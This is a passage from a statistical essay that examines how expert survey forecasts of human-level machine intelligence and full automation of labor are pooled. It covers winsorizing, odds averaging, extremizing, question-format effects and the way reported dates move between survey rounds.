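Fitted curves cause the same trouble. Adamczewski found that in nearly every year he might consider, many fitted curves had values that a computer couldn't distinguish from 0 or 1. Computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so a very confident optimist's forecast becomes certain while an equally confident sceptic's doesn't. Dan's curve rounds to exactly 100% after about 540 years, and steeper curves get there much sooner. Storing the log odds directly would fix the rounding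 but wouldn't help with the many respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

The usual fix is *winsorizing*, which replaces every answer beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 1%, for example, anything below 1% becomes 1% and anything above 99% becomes 99%. The result depends heavily on the limit. If 15% of a sample answer 0% and everyone else answers 50%, the geometric mean of the odds gives a combined probability of about 33% with a limit of 1%, but about 26% with a limit of 0.1%.

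| Lower limit | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| One in a million | 11% |
| None | 0% |

The average of the raw probabilities is 42.5%. The answers give no reason to favour one row over another, since a respondent who typed 0% could have meant one in fifty or one in a billion. Adamczewski says the choice of limit is highly subjective and massively affects the results, and rejects winsorized odds averages for a headline date.

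He does use them to show what the mean of CDFs implies. On the 2023 data, for both HLMI and FAOL, the mean of CDFs roughly matches a geometric mean of odds winsorized at 10% and 90%. He calls the comparison very informal. The result is consistent with a simulation by Sevilla, in which the two averages typically differed by no more than three percentage points when the individual probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, but by as much as 18 points when they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

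Adamczewski considers a limit of 10% quite extreme, because the fixed-probabilities format asks for the years at which the chance is 10% and 90%, and it would be odd to ask for those levels and then distrust them. This is a fair criticism of averaging probabilities if the survey's sceptics thought carefully before answering 0, but if many of them typed 0 to mean "unlikely", heavy distrust of extreme answers is about right.

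*Trimming* drops the most extreme forecasts instead of replacing them. If 15% of people answer 0%, an analyst would have to drop more than 15% of the forecasts at the bottom, and presumably as many at the top, to get a usable average of the odds. Dropping every forecast except the middle one gives the median.

### Two small panels

The odds average is easy to use on a small panel with no zeros. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, published AI forecasts by 11 of its members. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. By AGI, the group meant AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI that could replace all human labor.

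| Question | Published aggregate | Range of the 11 forecasts | With the two extremes put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 72% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Trimming changed the aggregates little, even where one person gave 99.5%, so they mainly reflect who was on the panel. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%.

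David Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each forecaster's answers, as AI Impacts does, and then took the geometric mean of the odds of the fitted curves. He did this while updating a review of AI timelines for the research institute Epoch. The pooled curve gave AGI a 28% chance by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. It reached 10% in 2024, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2104. He found the results close to the panel's existing aggregate. A gamma curve is never exactly zero after its starting date, so the method works unless a forecast is too extreme for the computer to represent, as many are in the ESPAI data.

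### Whether to sharpen the pooled forecast

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue for extremizing because of two distortions. Random errors near 0% and 100% have more room to go towards 50%, so they pull an average of probabilities that way. This arguably doesn't affect the mean of log odds. The second distortion affects every average. Forecasters hedge because they know they have only part of the evidence, and combining their forecasts doesn't remove the hedging, even though the group knows more than any member. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, cite a proof that any rule whose result stays between the individual forecasts is underconfident, as averaging probabilities is.

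The right amount of sharpening depends on where the forecasters started and how much their evidence overlaps. In Mennen's example, two experts each say 25% after seeing independent evidence. If both started at 50%, each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third, and their combined forecast should be 10%. If both started at 10%, each one's evidence triples the odds, and their combined forecast should be 50%. Ordinary extremizing assumes a start of 50%, but nobody knows whether AI researchers share a starting point for HLMI by 2047, or what it would be.

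Overlap in what the experts know further weakens the case for extremizing. Neyman warns in his thesis that treating several medical tests as independent when they tend to fail together makes someone far too confident. A reply to Mennen's post describes a simulation in which all the experts watch the same process and differ only in when they stop watching. Averaging odds beat averaging probabilities in that simulation, but extremizing made no sense because the best-informed expert already knew everything the others did.

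AI researchers are probably closer to that simulation than to experts with independent evidence. They read the same papers and use the same models. Much of their disagreement doesn't come from private evidence, since the randomly assigned answer format alone shifts their dates. There is also no good way to choose the power d. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best values in the data of Satopää and colleagues lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Theoretical work by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden suggests a value that approaches 1.73 on large panels, but this value is designed for the worst case and assumes that each additional forecaster adds less information than the one before. Neyman told Sevilla that d should ultimately come from data, which don't exist for HLMI.

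Extremizing never changes the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%, because odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1. It only narrows the curve around that year. With d = 1.5, the year in which the panel's curve reaches 10% moves from 5.7 to 11, and the year in which it reaches 90% moves from 85 to 65.

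## Combining different wordings of the question

The pooling rules so far treat all the curves as answers to one question. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked four versions of that question. Each version asked about either tasks (HLMI) or occupations (FAOL), and asked for either years or probabilities. The survey software assigned each person a version at random, so the four groups should hold similar opinions on average. The table shows each group's median raw answers, tabulated by Adamczewski, with the range of the middle 70% in brackets.

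| Version | Earliest point | Middle point | Latest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities | 10% chance: 5 years (2–20) | 50% chance: 20 years (7–50) | 90% chance: 50 years (15–100) |
| HLMI, fixed-years | 10 years: 10% (0–50%) | 20 years: 30% (4–75%) | 40 years: 50% (10–95%) |
| FAOL, fixed-probabilities | 10% chance: 40 years (10–100) | 50% chance: 70 years (20–200) | 90% chance: 100 years (35–500) |
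| FAOL, fixed-years | 10 years: 0% (0–10%) | 20 years: 2% (0–30%) | 50 years: 10% (0–60%) |

For HLMI, the median answer reaches a 50% chance after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 40 years in the fixed-years format. For FAOL, it reaches 50% after 70 years in the fixed-probabilities format, but is still only 10% at year 50 in the fixed-years format. At least half of the fixed-years group never gave FAOL more than a 10% chance, so we can't tell from these answers how far apart the formats are at the 50% level. The median answer for FAOL reaches 10% after 40 years with fixed probabilities and 50 years with fixed years, compared with 5 and 10 years for HLMI.

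### The effect of the answer format

The format changes the answers to narrow questions as well as broad ones. Adamczewski found that the fixed-years group's median answer was a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues had found that the format affected answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, and had also seen effects in their pilot studies. The fixed-years format again produced later dates in 2022 and 2023.

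Grace and colleagues average the fitted HLMI curves of each question format separately. In their 2024 preprint, this puts the 50% point 17 years away (2040) for the fixed-probabilities group and twice as far, 34 years away (2057), for the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 lies between them. Some of the gap may come from fixed-years respondents who split 100% among three periods and were not removed in data cleaning.

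Grace and colleagues made a similar comparison in their paper on the 2016 survey. They plotted one averaged curve for each format and a third that combines the two, and used the combined curve for their headline result. They also estimated the effect on individuals by regressing the logarithm of each respondent's median time until HLMI on format, region, seniority, citations and gender. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34. Since e^(−0.34) is 0.71, people who answered in that format gave medians about 29% shorter than similar people who answered in the other.

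That estimate is imprecise, since its standard error of 0.17 implies a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% shorter. Region had a larger effect. A first degree from North America instead of Asia had a coefficient of 1.05, which multiplies the median by 2.9. The factor of two in 2023 doesn't show that the format effect had grown by then, because it compares the 50% points of two averaged curves, while the regression compares individual medians.

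### What a pooled date means when the groups differ

To get the 2047 date, Grace and colleagues put both groups' curves into one mean. They write in the preprint that they combined the formats "with equal weight". For any weight w on the fixed-probabilities group, the pooled curve is

F̄(t) = w × F̄ₚ(t) + (1 − w) × F̄ᵧ(t)

where F̄ₚ is the average curve of the fixed-probabilities group and F̄ᵧ that of the fixed-years group. If every person counts once, w is simply the share of respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format. The software assigned the formats with equal odds, so w should be close to one half without any adjustment. Exclusions could have tilted it, but not by much. They removed under 8% of all sets of answers, so even if every excluded set had come from one format, that format would have kept 46% of the weight.

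A simple model shows how the date depends on w. The mean answers of the fixed-years group for HLMI were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6% at 10, 20 and 40 years. An exponential curve with a median of 34 years gives 18.4%, 33.5% and 55.8%, so it describes that group's average well. For the fixed-probabilities group, we can use an exponential curve with a median of 17 years, although here the shape is an assumption. Write x for 2^(−t/34), the probability that the fixed-years curve still leaves for the time after year t. The other curve leaves x², and the pooled curve reaches 50% when

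w x² + (1 − w) x = 1/2

With w at one half, x is 0.618 and t is 23.6 years, which agrees with the published 24.

| Weight on the fixed-probabilities group | Pooled 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34 |
| 25% | 28 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 100% | 17 |

The researchers' opinions are the same in every row. If AI Impacts had given three quarters of its sample the fixed-probabilities format, it would have published a date around 2043 instead of 2047. The pooled date always lies between the dates of the two groups, as it does for any subgroups of a sample, but where it falls between them depends on the survey's design. Small imbalances have little effect, since in this model the most lopsided exclusions possible would move the date by less than a year.

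### Four ways to treat the formats

The simplest choice is to pool by person, giving every curve the same weight. This works for the ESPAI formats because the groups are nearly equal in size. It would work badly in a survey where one format had a lower response rate or a stricter data-cleaning rule, because that format would get less weight for reasons unrelated to AI.

An analyst can avoid that by weighting the formats equally, averaging the curves within each group and then averaging the two results. Equal weights are a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know which format is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues write in the preprint that they don't know. In the model above, the two groups give HLMI about a 62% and a 39% chance of arriving by year 24. The average, 50%, is within 12 percentage points of both. The truth may lie outside that range, though, since both formats could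 push people's answers in the same direction.

Evidence on accuracy could justify unequal weights. The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, with around 250 estimates for each, and each respondent answered in the same format throughout. Anyone with the raw data could fit separate curves for each format and check which group did better on the tasks whose outcomes are now clear. Doing well on tasks a few years away wouldn't prove that a format also works for HLMI, but it would be a better reason for a weight than having no evidence on accuracy.

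The third option is to report both dates, 2040 and 2057. This adds little length and shows readers that the format alone makes a difference of 17 years. It also helps with comparisons to earlier work. Grace and colleagues note that surveys of HLMI timelines shortly before 2016 used the fixed-probabilities format, so their dates should be compared with that format's forecast of 17 years, not the pooled 24.

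Comparisons between rounds can also use a single format, so that the results don't depend on how the formats are weighted. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities answers to test whether forecasts had moved between 2022 and 2023. They used Yuen's test, which compares means after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. Forecasts were significantly earlier in 2023 for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). The preprint reports that the trimmed means differed by about 12 years for HLMI and 38 for FAOL.

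Finally, an analyst can model the format effect, as the 2016 regression does. The model can put an interval around the effect and separate it from the effects of region or seniority, adjusting for any regional imbalance between the formats. But the analyst must still decide which format to predict for. Setting the format variable halfway between the two gives the geometric mean of the two dates, which for 17 and 34 years is 24. This matches the pooled date because both methods treat the formats as equally trustworthy.

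The choice matters more for FAOL. The fixed-years group's mean answer was 25% at 50 years, so its average curve reaches 50% at a date that no question covered and that depends on the fitted formula. With equal weights, these extrapolated curves make up half of the average behind the published FAOL date of 2116. Someone who wants to use only what respondents described could quote the fixed-probabilities median of 70 years, or 2093, and mention that the other group's answers imply a later date.

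### Tasks against occupations

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ far more than forecasts from the two question formats do. The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in every survey round for which Grace and colleagues give figures.

| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
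| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 27% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 30% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 31% |

The order of the dates is odd, and so is the gap between them. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues conclude that reaching HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close. Read literally, FAOL is if anything the easier condition, because it only requires that the machines could be built. The survey software randomly chose which question each person saw, so the FAOL group's date should be no later than the HLMI group's, but it is about 70 years later.

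Grace and colleagues publish the two dates separately and say they don't know what causes the gap. They don't argue explicitly against pooling, but the explanations they consider are also the best reasons for keeping the dates separate. The definitions differ, and the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. FAOL respondents also answer about particular jobs first, and only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

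The instruction to assume no major disruption to science probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose that both groups have the same event in mind, and that the FAOL group's forecasts are lower only because they allow for disruption. The probability of the event within 10 years is then at least the probability of no disruption in that time multiplied by the forecast that assumes none. The fixed-years groups' mean answers at 10 years were 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI, so the chance of no disruption could be at most 6.0 / 18.3, or 33%. Researchers would therefore have to think the chance of major disruption within a decade is at least about two thirds. The answers at 20 years imply almost the same figure, 65%. It seems unlikely that many researchers are that pessimistic.

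The other differences are harder to check. Thinking about particular jobs may help people notice obstacles they miss when thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. The occupations respondents most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, their own field. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people count physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

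### Merging them with equal weight

Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to both wordings into a single estimate of when all tasks or occupations will be automatable. He argues that the questions are so similar that we should in principle expect the same answer to both, so they can be treated as two framings of one question. He also argues that most readers will remember only one number even if two are published, and that publishing two lets people pick the one that fits their preconceptions. As support, he notes that articles mostly cite the HLMI date. He is only moderately confident that merging the estimates is an improvement.

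Adamczewski puts the fitted curves for both wordings into one collection and combines them with the same pooling rule as before. Since 1,714 people answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL, pooling by person would give HLMI 69% of the weight. That share depends on how many people AI Impacts chose to show each question, which changes slightly between surveys, so the merged date could move even if nobody's opinion changed. Adamczewski resamples the FAOL answers to give the two wordings equal weight.

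*Resampling* here means drawing answers at random from the smaller group, putting each one back after drawing it, until the group is as large as the other. To reach 1,714, an analyst draws each FAOL answer 2.2 times on average. In the fixed-years answers for 20 years, the mean was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Pooling by person gives 27.7%, while weighting the two groups equally, as resampling does, gives 23.5%.

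In 1,714 random draws from the 774 FAOL answers, about 11% of the respondents never come up and about 7% come up five times or more. This adds noise to the merged curve, with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 percentage points in any year, so the result changes slightly each time unless the analyst fixes the random draw. Exact weights have the same effect without the noise. Each HLMI curve gets a weight of 1/(2 × 1,714) and each FAOL curve gets 1/(2 × 774), and the weights sum to 1.

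Resampling also adds no information. The enlarged collection has 3,428 curves, but only 2,488 people answered. Because the smaller group carries half the weight, the merged mean is about as precise as one from 2,130 equally weighted people, if opinions vary equally within both groups. A bootstrap that treated the 3,428 curves as separate respondents would give an interval about a fifth too narrow. The correct procedure is to resample the original respondents within each wording and then apply the weights.

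Weighting the two wordings equally doesn't guarantee that the formats are weighted equally, so a careful analyst would give each of the four versions a quarter of the weight. Pooling by person instead gives each HLMI format about 34% of the weight and each FAOL format about 16%.

Exact weights also work for the median of CDFs, the rule Adamczewski prefers for his merged curve. With equal weights on the wordings, that curve reaches 50% in the year when the share of HLMI respondents who give at least a 50% chance and the corresponding share of FAOL respondents add up to 100%. In the fixed-probabilities answers alone, those shares are about 50% and 15% by year 20, which is too low, and at least 85% and at least 15% by year 50. The merged median is therefore between 20 and 50 years, compared with separate medians of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The full merged curve, which includes the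 later fixed-years answers, reaches 50% in 2073.

### Whether there is an opinion to average

Adamczewski remarks that expert opinion may be undefined or unstable, because answers depend so strongly on the wording. This is also an objection to his own approach, because if he is right, averaging the answers would produce a precise date for a belief that nobody holds.

Grace and colleagues concede much of this in both versions of their paper. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question greatly change the answers, then even the aggregate answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. Their extreme example is a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart.

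Adamczewski replies that the separate results should be available, but that useful results require aggregation and that science routinely combines things that are only partly alike. He adds that earlier analyses already averaged over wordings. They kept HLMI and FAOL apart but pooled the two answer formats, which the objection, applied consistently, would also require separating. He claims that the earlier analyses never presented the formats separately, which isn't quite right, because both the 2017 paper and the 2024 preprint plot a curve for each format. But his main point holds, because every headline date from the survey, including 2047, is an average over formats whose results differ by a factor of two.

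How far the reply justifies merging HLMI with FAOL depends on whether people who read the two questions had the same event in mind. The formats ask about the same event and differ only in which points on the curve they request, so any gap between them is an error in how people answer, and averaging them makes sense when nobody knows which is better. If FAOL respondents were thinking of employers replacing their staff, or of robots doing physical work, they gave a reasonable answer to a different question. The merged curve then gives equal weight to two different events, and its 50% date is a forecast for neither. The disruption calculation slightly favours a shared event, since the one difference written into the instructions can't explain the gap, but the misreadings that Grace and colleagues suspect would point the other way.

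A critic could also accept the parallel and conclude that the 2047 date shouldn't be published either. If answers that change with the wording show no settled opinion, the date from each of the four versions is arbitrary, and reporting them separately wouldn't fix that. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the level of all these dates, merged or not.

Some comparisons between surveys and between groups of respondents hold across different wordings. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier by 13 years for HLMI and by 48 for FAOL, and the fixed-years forecast for HLMI alone was 34 years, shorter than the pooled 37 years from the round before. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave earlier dates than those from North America on both HLMI and FAOL (104 years against 169 on FAOL). These patterns wouldn't repeat if wording determined the answers entirely. There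 are exceptions, such as the change between 2016 and 2022, when HLMI moved one year earlier while FAOL moved 26 years later, although only 97 people answered on FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. An analyst can thus trust a comparison made within one wording more than any single date, and merging the wordings is safe for comparisons only if the weights stay the same.

If questions are merged because they concern the same event, a third question in the survey is also a candidate. It asks people how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. At a constant pace, someone who has seen 20% of the distance covered in 5 years would expect the rest to take another 20 years. Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that the median projection was 19 years. This method can't be pooled with the probability curves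 from the other wordings, because it yields one date per person without probabilities and concerns a single area instead of all tasks. It is still a rough check on the two wordings, and its median is far closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

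## How far the reported date moves with each choice

The 2023 survey is useful for comparing these choices because Adamczewski published dates for three aggregate curves built from its answers. For HLMI and FAOL, he followed Grace and colleagues, who fit gamma curves by squared error and take the mean of the CDFs. For the merged curve, he used his preferred settings, flexible curves and the median of the CDFs, and weighted the two wordings equally.

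| Question | Individual curves | Combined by | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean of CDFs | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean of CDFs | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median of CDFs | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 2047, 2073 or 2110 depending on the row, and the 80% date ranges from 2103 to 2843. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so these differences don't come from one group being better informed or more optimistic.

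### Two dates for FAOL

The table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but Grace and colleagues published 2116. Adamczewski quotes 2116 later in the same report and doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is the change of software. AI Impacts had produced the earlier results with notebooks whose steps someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order, and Adamczewski replaced them with a new program. Slight differences in cleaning or fitting the data could easily account for six years. The 2110 could also be a copying error, since the row above gives the same year as the 80% date for HLMI.

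Whatever the cause, six years on the FAOL curve correspond to only about three percentage points of probability. The curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, about half a point a year, and the difference is probably under three points because the curve is flattening by then. The HLMI curve is more than twice as steep near its 50% date, and three points there would move the date by about two years. Earlier corrections fit this pattern. The 2022 date for HLMI moved by one year when it was restated, while the 2016 date for FAOL is 2138 in the preprint and 2136 in the 2025 paper. The 2110 date is best compared only with other dates in Adamczewski's table, and the 2116 date only with other dates in the papers.

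### Merging and the median, one at a time

The merged row differs from the HLMI row in three ways, so the table can't show which change moved the date. It omits the intermediate step, which is the mean of CDFs for HLMI and FAOL together, with equal weights and the original gamma fits. That step can be estimated from the published points.

The average of the HLMI and FAOL curves is a little over 35% in 2051 and 65% in 2110, when HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%. If both curves rise in straight lines between the published points, the average reaches 50% in about 2080. If they rise evenly with the logarithm of the time since the survey, which suits their flattening shape better, it reaches 50% in about 2071. The same logarithmic method gives a 20% date of about 2036.

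The 80% date is harder to estimate because it lies beyond the last published point for HLMI. Even if HLMI were at 100%, FAOL would have to reach 60% for the average to reach 80%. FAOL rises from 20% to 50% as the time since the survey triples, from 28 years to 87. At that pace it would reach 60% around 2150, but it climbs more slowly after 50%, so the merged mean can't plausibly reach 80% before 2150.

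| Step | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, gamma curves, mean of CDFs | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL added with equal weight (estimate) | about 2036 | 2071 to 2080 | after 2150 |
| Flexible curves and the median instead | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging moves the 50% date by 24 to 33 years. Switching to flexible curves and the median then changes it by only a few years, and could move it either way. At 20%, merging adds about five years and the median another twelve. At 80%, merging pushes the date past 2150 and the median brings it back to 2103. Because these two large shifts nearly cancel out, the 80% dates for HLMI (2110) and the merged curve (2103) are close, even though the 80% date depends heavily on the method.

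The answers on HLMI alone confirm that using the median instead of the mean of CDFs changes the 50% date little, making it three to six years later. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean of CDFs reaches 50% in 2040 and the median answer is 2043. In the fixed-years format, the mean reaches 50% in 2057 and the median answer in 2063. Adamczewski also says that his settings, applied to HLMI and FAOL separately, give 50% dates very similar to the published ones.

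### The choices in order of size

| Choice | Effect on the 50% date | Effect elsewhere on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Curve family and loss function | Barely visible | Barely visible |
| Mean or median of CDFs | 3 to 6 years for HLMI | About 12 years at 20% and more than 45 at 80%, for the merged curve |
| Fixed-years or fixed-probabilities | 17 years for HLMI | 5 years at 10%, in the median answers on HLMI |
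| HLMI or FAOL | 63 years | 20 years at 20% and 733 years at 80% |

The choice of curve family moves the reported date least, even though gamma curves fitted by squared error misrepresent many individual forecasts. Adamczewski rated each of his changes by its numerical effect and by his confidence that it was an improvement. Flexible curves have a minimal effect, though he is highly confident in them. Using the median has a large effect, but he has very low confidence in it because he chose it only for giving the same answer whether one works with probabilities or with years. He calls the mean a reasonable option. The choice between mean and median matters much more for the early and late dates, but there is no strong reason to prefer either.

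The order of importance also depends on which date someone publishes. For a 50% date, the definition matters most, then the answer format, and the choice between the mean and the median makes little difference. For an 80% date, using the mean instead of the median can move the result by half a century or more.

### Why the mean and the median separate at the ends

These raw 2023 answers in the fixed-years format show the reason for this pattern, even before anyone fits a curve to them.

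| Chance of | Median answer | Mean answer | Mean minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 18.3% | 8.3 points |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 34.7% | 4.7 points |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 54.6% | 4.6 points |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 6.0% | 6.0 points |
| FAOL within 20 years | 2% | 12.3% | 10.3 points |
| FAOL within 50 years | 10% | 24.7% | 14.7 points |

Because probabilities can't go below zero, answers below a low median must be close to it, while answers above it can be anywhere up to 100%. For FAOL within 20 years, half of the respondents gave 2% or less, but 15% of all respondents gave at least 30%. They alone add at least 4.5 points to the mean, whereas the median doesn't depend on how high their answers are.

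The median probability is higher for later years, which leaves less room above it and more below, and eventually the skew reverses. The questions on HLMI stop too early to show this, but those about retail salespeople do not. Adamczewski found that answers for 2033 had a long tail of high probabilities. For 2073, the median was 90%, more than a quarter of respondents gave 100%, and the long tail was of low probabilities. The mean therefore starts above the median and ends below it. He saw the same crossing in all six milestones he plotted, which were HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations that every FAOL respondent considers. The two curves tend to cross near the middle of the probability scale, which is why the 50% date moves so little.

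The FAOL answers are not only skewed to one side. In the extreme case, each respondent would be certain of one date. The mean of CDFs would then be the share of respondents whose date had passed, so its 20% date would be the date given by the person a fifth of the way through a list sorted from earliest to latest. The median curve would stay at zero until the middle person's date and then jump to 100%. Both curves would reach 50% in the same year, but at every other probability their dates would differ by as much as the respondents' dates do.

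The real answers on full automation of labor (FAOL) partly resemble this case, since they form two opposed clusters in 2080 and 2100. By 2200 the median is above the mean.

The median FAOL curve is therefore much steeper than the mean curve. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance, 60 years apart. The published mean curve reaches 10% in 2037 and takes about 800 more years to reach 80%.

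The HLMI answers are skewed but form a single group, so the mean and the median are closer together. For a 10-year horizon, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentile answers were 0%, 10% and 50%, which is lopsided. For a 40-year horizon, they were 10%, 50% and 95%, which is nearly symmetrical.

Merging the wordings leaves the individual curves skewed upward in 2048 and downward in 2103. In 2048, when the merged median is 20%, a quarter of the curves are below 1% and a quarter are above 60%. In 2103, when the median is 80%, a quarter are below 25% and a quarter are at nearly 100%. The equal-weight mean estimated above is about 35% in 2048 and 65% in 2110, so in both years it is closer to 50% than the median is.

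### Changes between survey rounds

All these shifts come from one set of answers. AI Impacts has also repeated the survey, and the reported dates have moved by similar amounts between rounds.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

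Grace and colleagues computed the dates for 2016 to 2023 from averaged gamma curves, so those three rows are comparable. The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the about fourteen months before the next survey. That 13-year move is larger than any shift from choosing the mean or the median, but smaller than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats. Comparing a pooled date from one survey with a single-format date from another could therefore create a false change of this size or hide a real one.

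The reported date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 under every method for which there are figures. Both wordings moved earlier, at the 10% date as well as the 50% date, and the fixed-probabilities answers show a significant fall on their own. Because both curves moved earlier, a merged curve would almost certainly have done so too, whatever weights the analyst chose. Forecasts for narrower questions also tended to move earlier, but by less. Of the 32 AI tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

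From 2016 to 2022, the 50% date moved differently under the two wordings, but the 10% date moved later under both. A merged series with equal weights would therefore probably show researchers becoming more sceptical, whereas the 50% date for HLMI alone barely changed.

The 50% dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2023, but the 10% dates moved one or two years later. Grace and colleagues found later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three. The automation dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers also moved later, and only the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The aggregation rule did not change, so someone could describe forecasts over those seven years as shortening or lengthening just by choosing which milestone to quote.

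Part of the change in 10% dates comes from the passage of time. Respondents in 2016 gave a date of 2025, which was nine years away, and respondents in 2023 gave 2027, which was four years away. The date moved two years later, while the expected wait fell by more than half.

A change in who responds could also move the dates. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and AI Impacts found that they were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. If they made up half of invitees, they would be about 42% of respondents, and correcting for that would make the date roughly one year earlier. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues instead of two in 2023, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. Both effects are far too small to explain a 13-year fall.

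### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

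Portfolio doesn't describe how AI Impacts fitted or combined the curves, and the other public evidence is only indirect. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his program for later rounds, and AI Impacts recommended his report and invited others to use the code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But the program can produce a mean or a median from gamma or flexible curves, so even if AI Impacts used it, that wouldn't show which method they chose.

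Portfolio lists dates of 2061, 2059 and 2047 for the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2016 and 2023 dates match the original analysis, so AI Impacts hasn't replaced them with medians, and the separate FAOL date means it hasn't merged the wordings either. The 2022 date is the one AI Impacts first published, not the 2060 that Grace and colleagues later gave. This suggests that nobody recomputed the earlier dates with the 2024 code. The 2024 date probably comes from averaged gamma curves as well, but this is an inference from the numbers, and anyone relying on the comparison should check it against AI Impacts' own write-up.

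For HLMI, we can be fairly confident that forecasts moved earlier, even if AI Impacts changed its method in 2024. In 2023 the median gave a later 50% date than the mean in both formats, so switching to the median in 2024 would probably have pushed the date later. The underlying forecasts would then have moved earlier by more than the reported five years. Switching to flexible curves would have barely changed the date.

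Random variation in who responded is also too small to explain the change in the HLMI date between the two rounds. If the same shares of respondents saw each wording as in 2023, about 980 people answered on HLMI and 440 on FAOL. A rough calculation from the spread of the 2023 answers then gives a margin of error of about two years either way for the change.

The change in the FAOL date is less certain. The published date moved 18 years earlier, from 2116 to 2098. But if AI Impacts used Adamczewski's program in 2024, the comparable date for 2023 may be 2110, which would make the change 12 years. The FAOL curve is also so flat around those years that the margin of error from chance alone is ten years or more. The 2024 round is therefore good evidence that HLMI forecasts moved earlier again, but weak evidence about FAOL forecasts.

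AI Impacts may also be reaching a somewhat different population each year with the same invitation rule. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues.

### Comparisons that mix methods

Adamczewski's merged date comes from the 2023 answers, though it is easy to mistake for a new forecast because AI Impacts (2024) posted his report in December, while it was collecting answers for the fourth round. His 50% date is 2073 and the fourth round's is 2042, but the 31-year difference is little evidence of a change in opinion, partly because his date includes FAOL and 2042 is for HLMI alone. The like-for-like comparison is between the HLMI dates, which are 2047 from the 2023 answers and 2042 from the fourth round.

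Zhang and colleagues' date of 2060 came from median gamma parameters, so it does not belong in the series of ESPAI dates, even though it is close to the 2061 from the 2016 round and the 2060 from the 2022 round.

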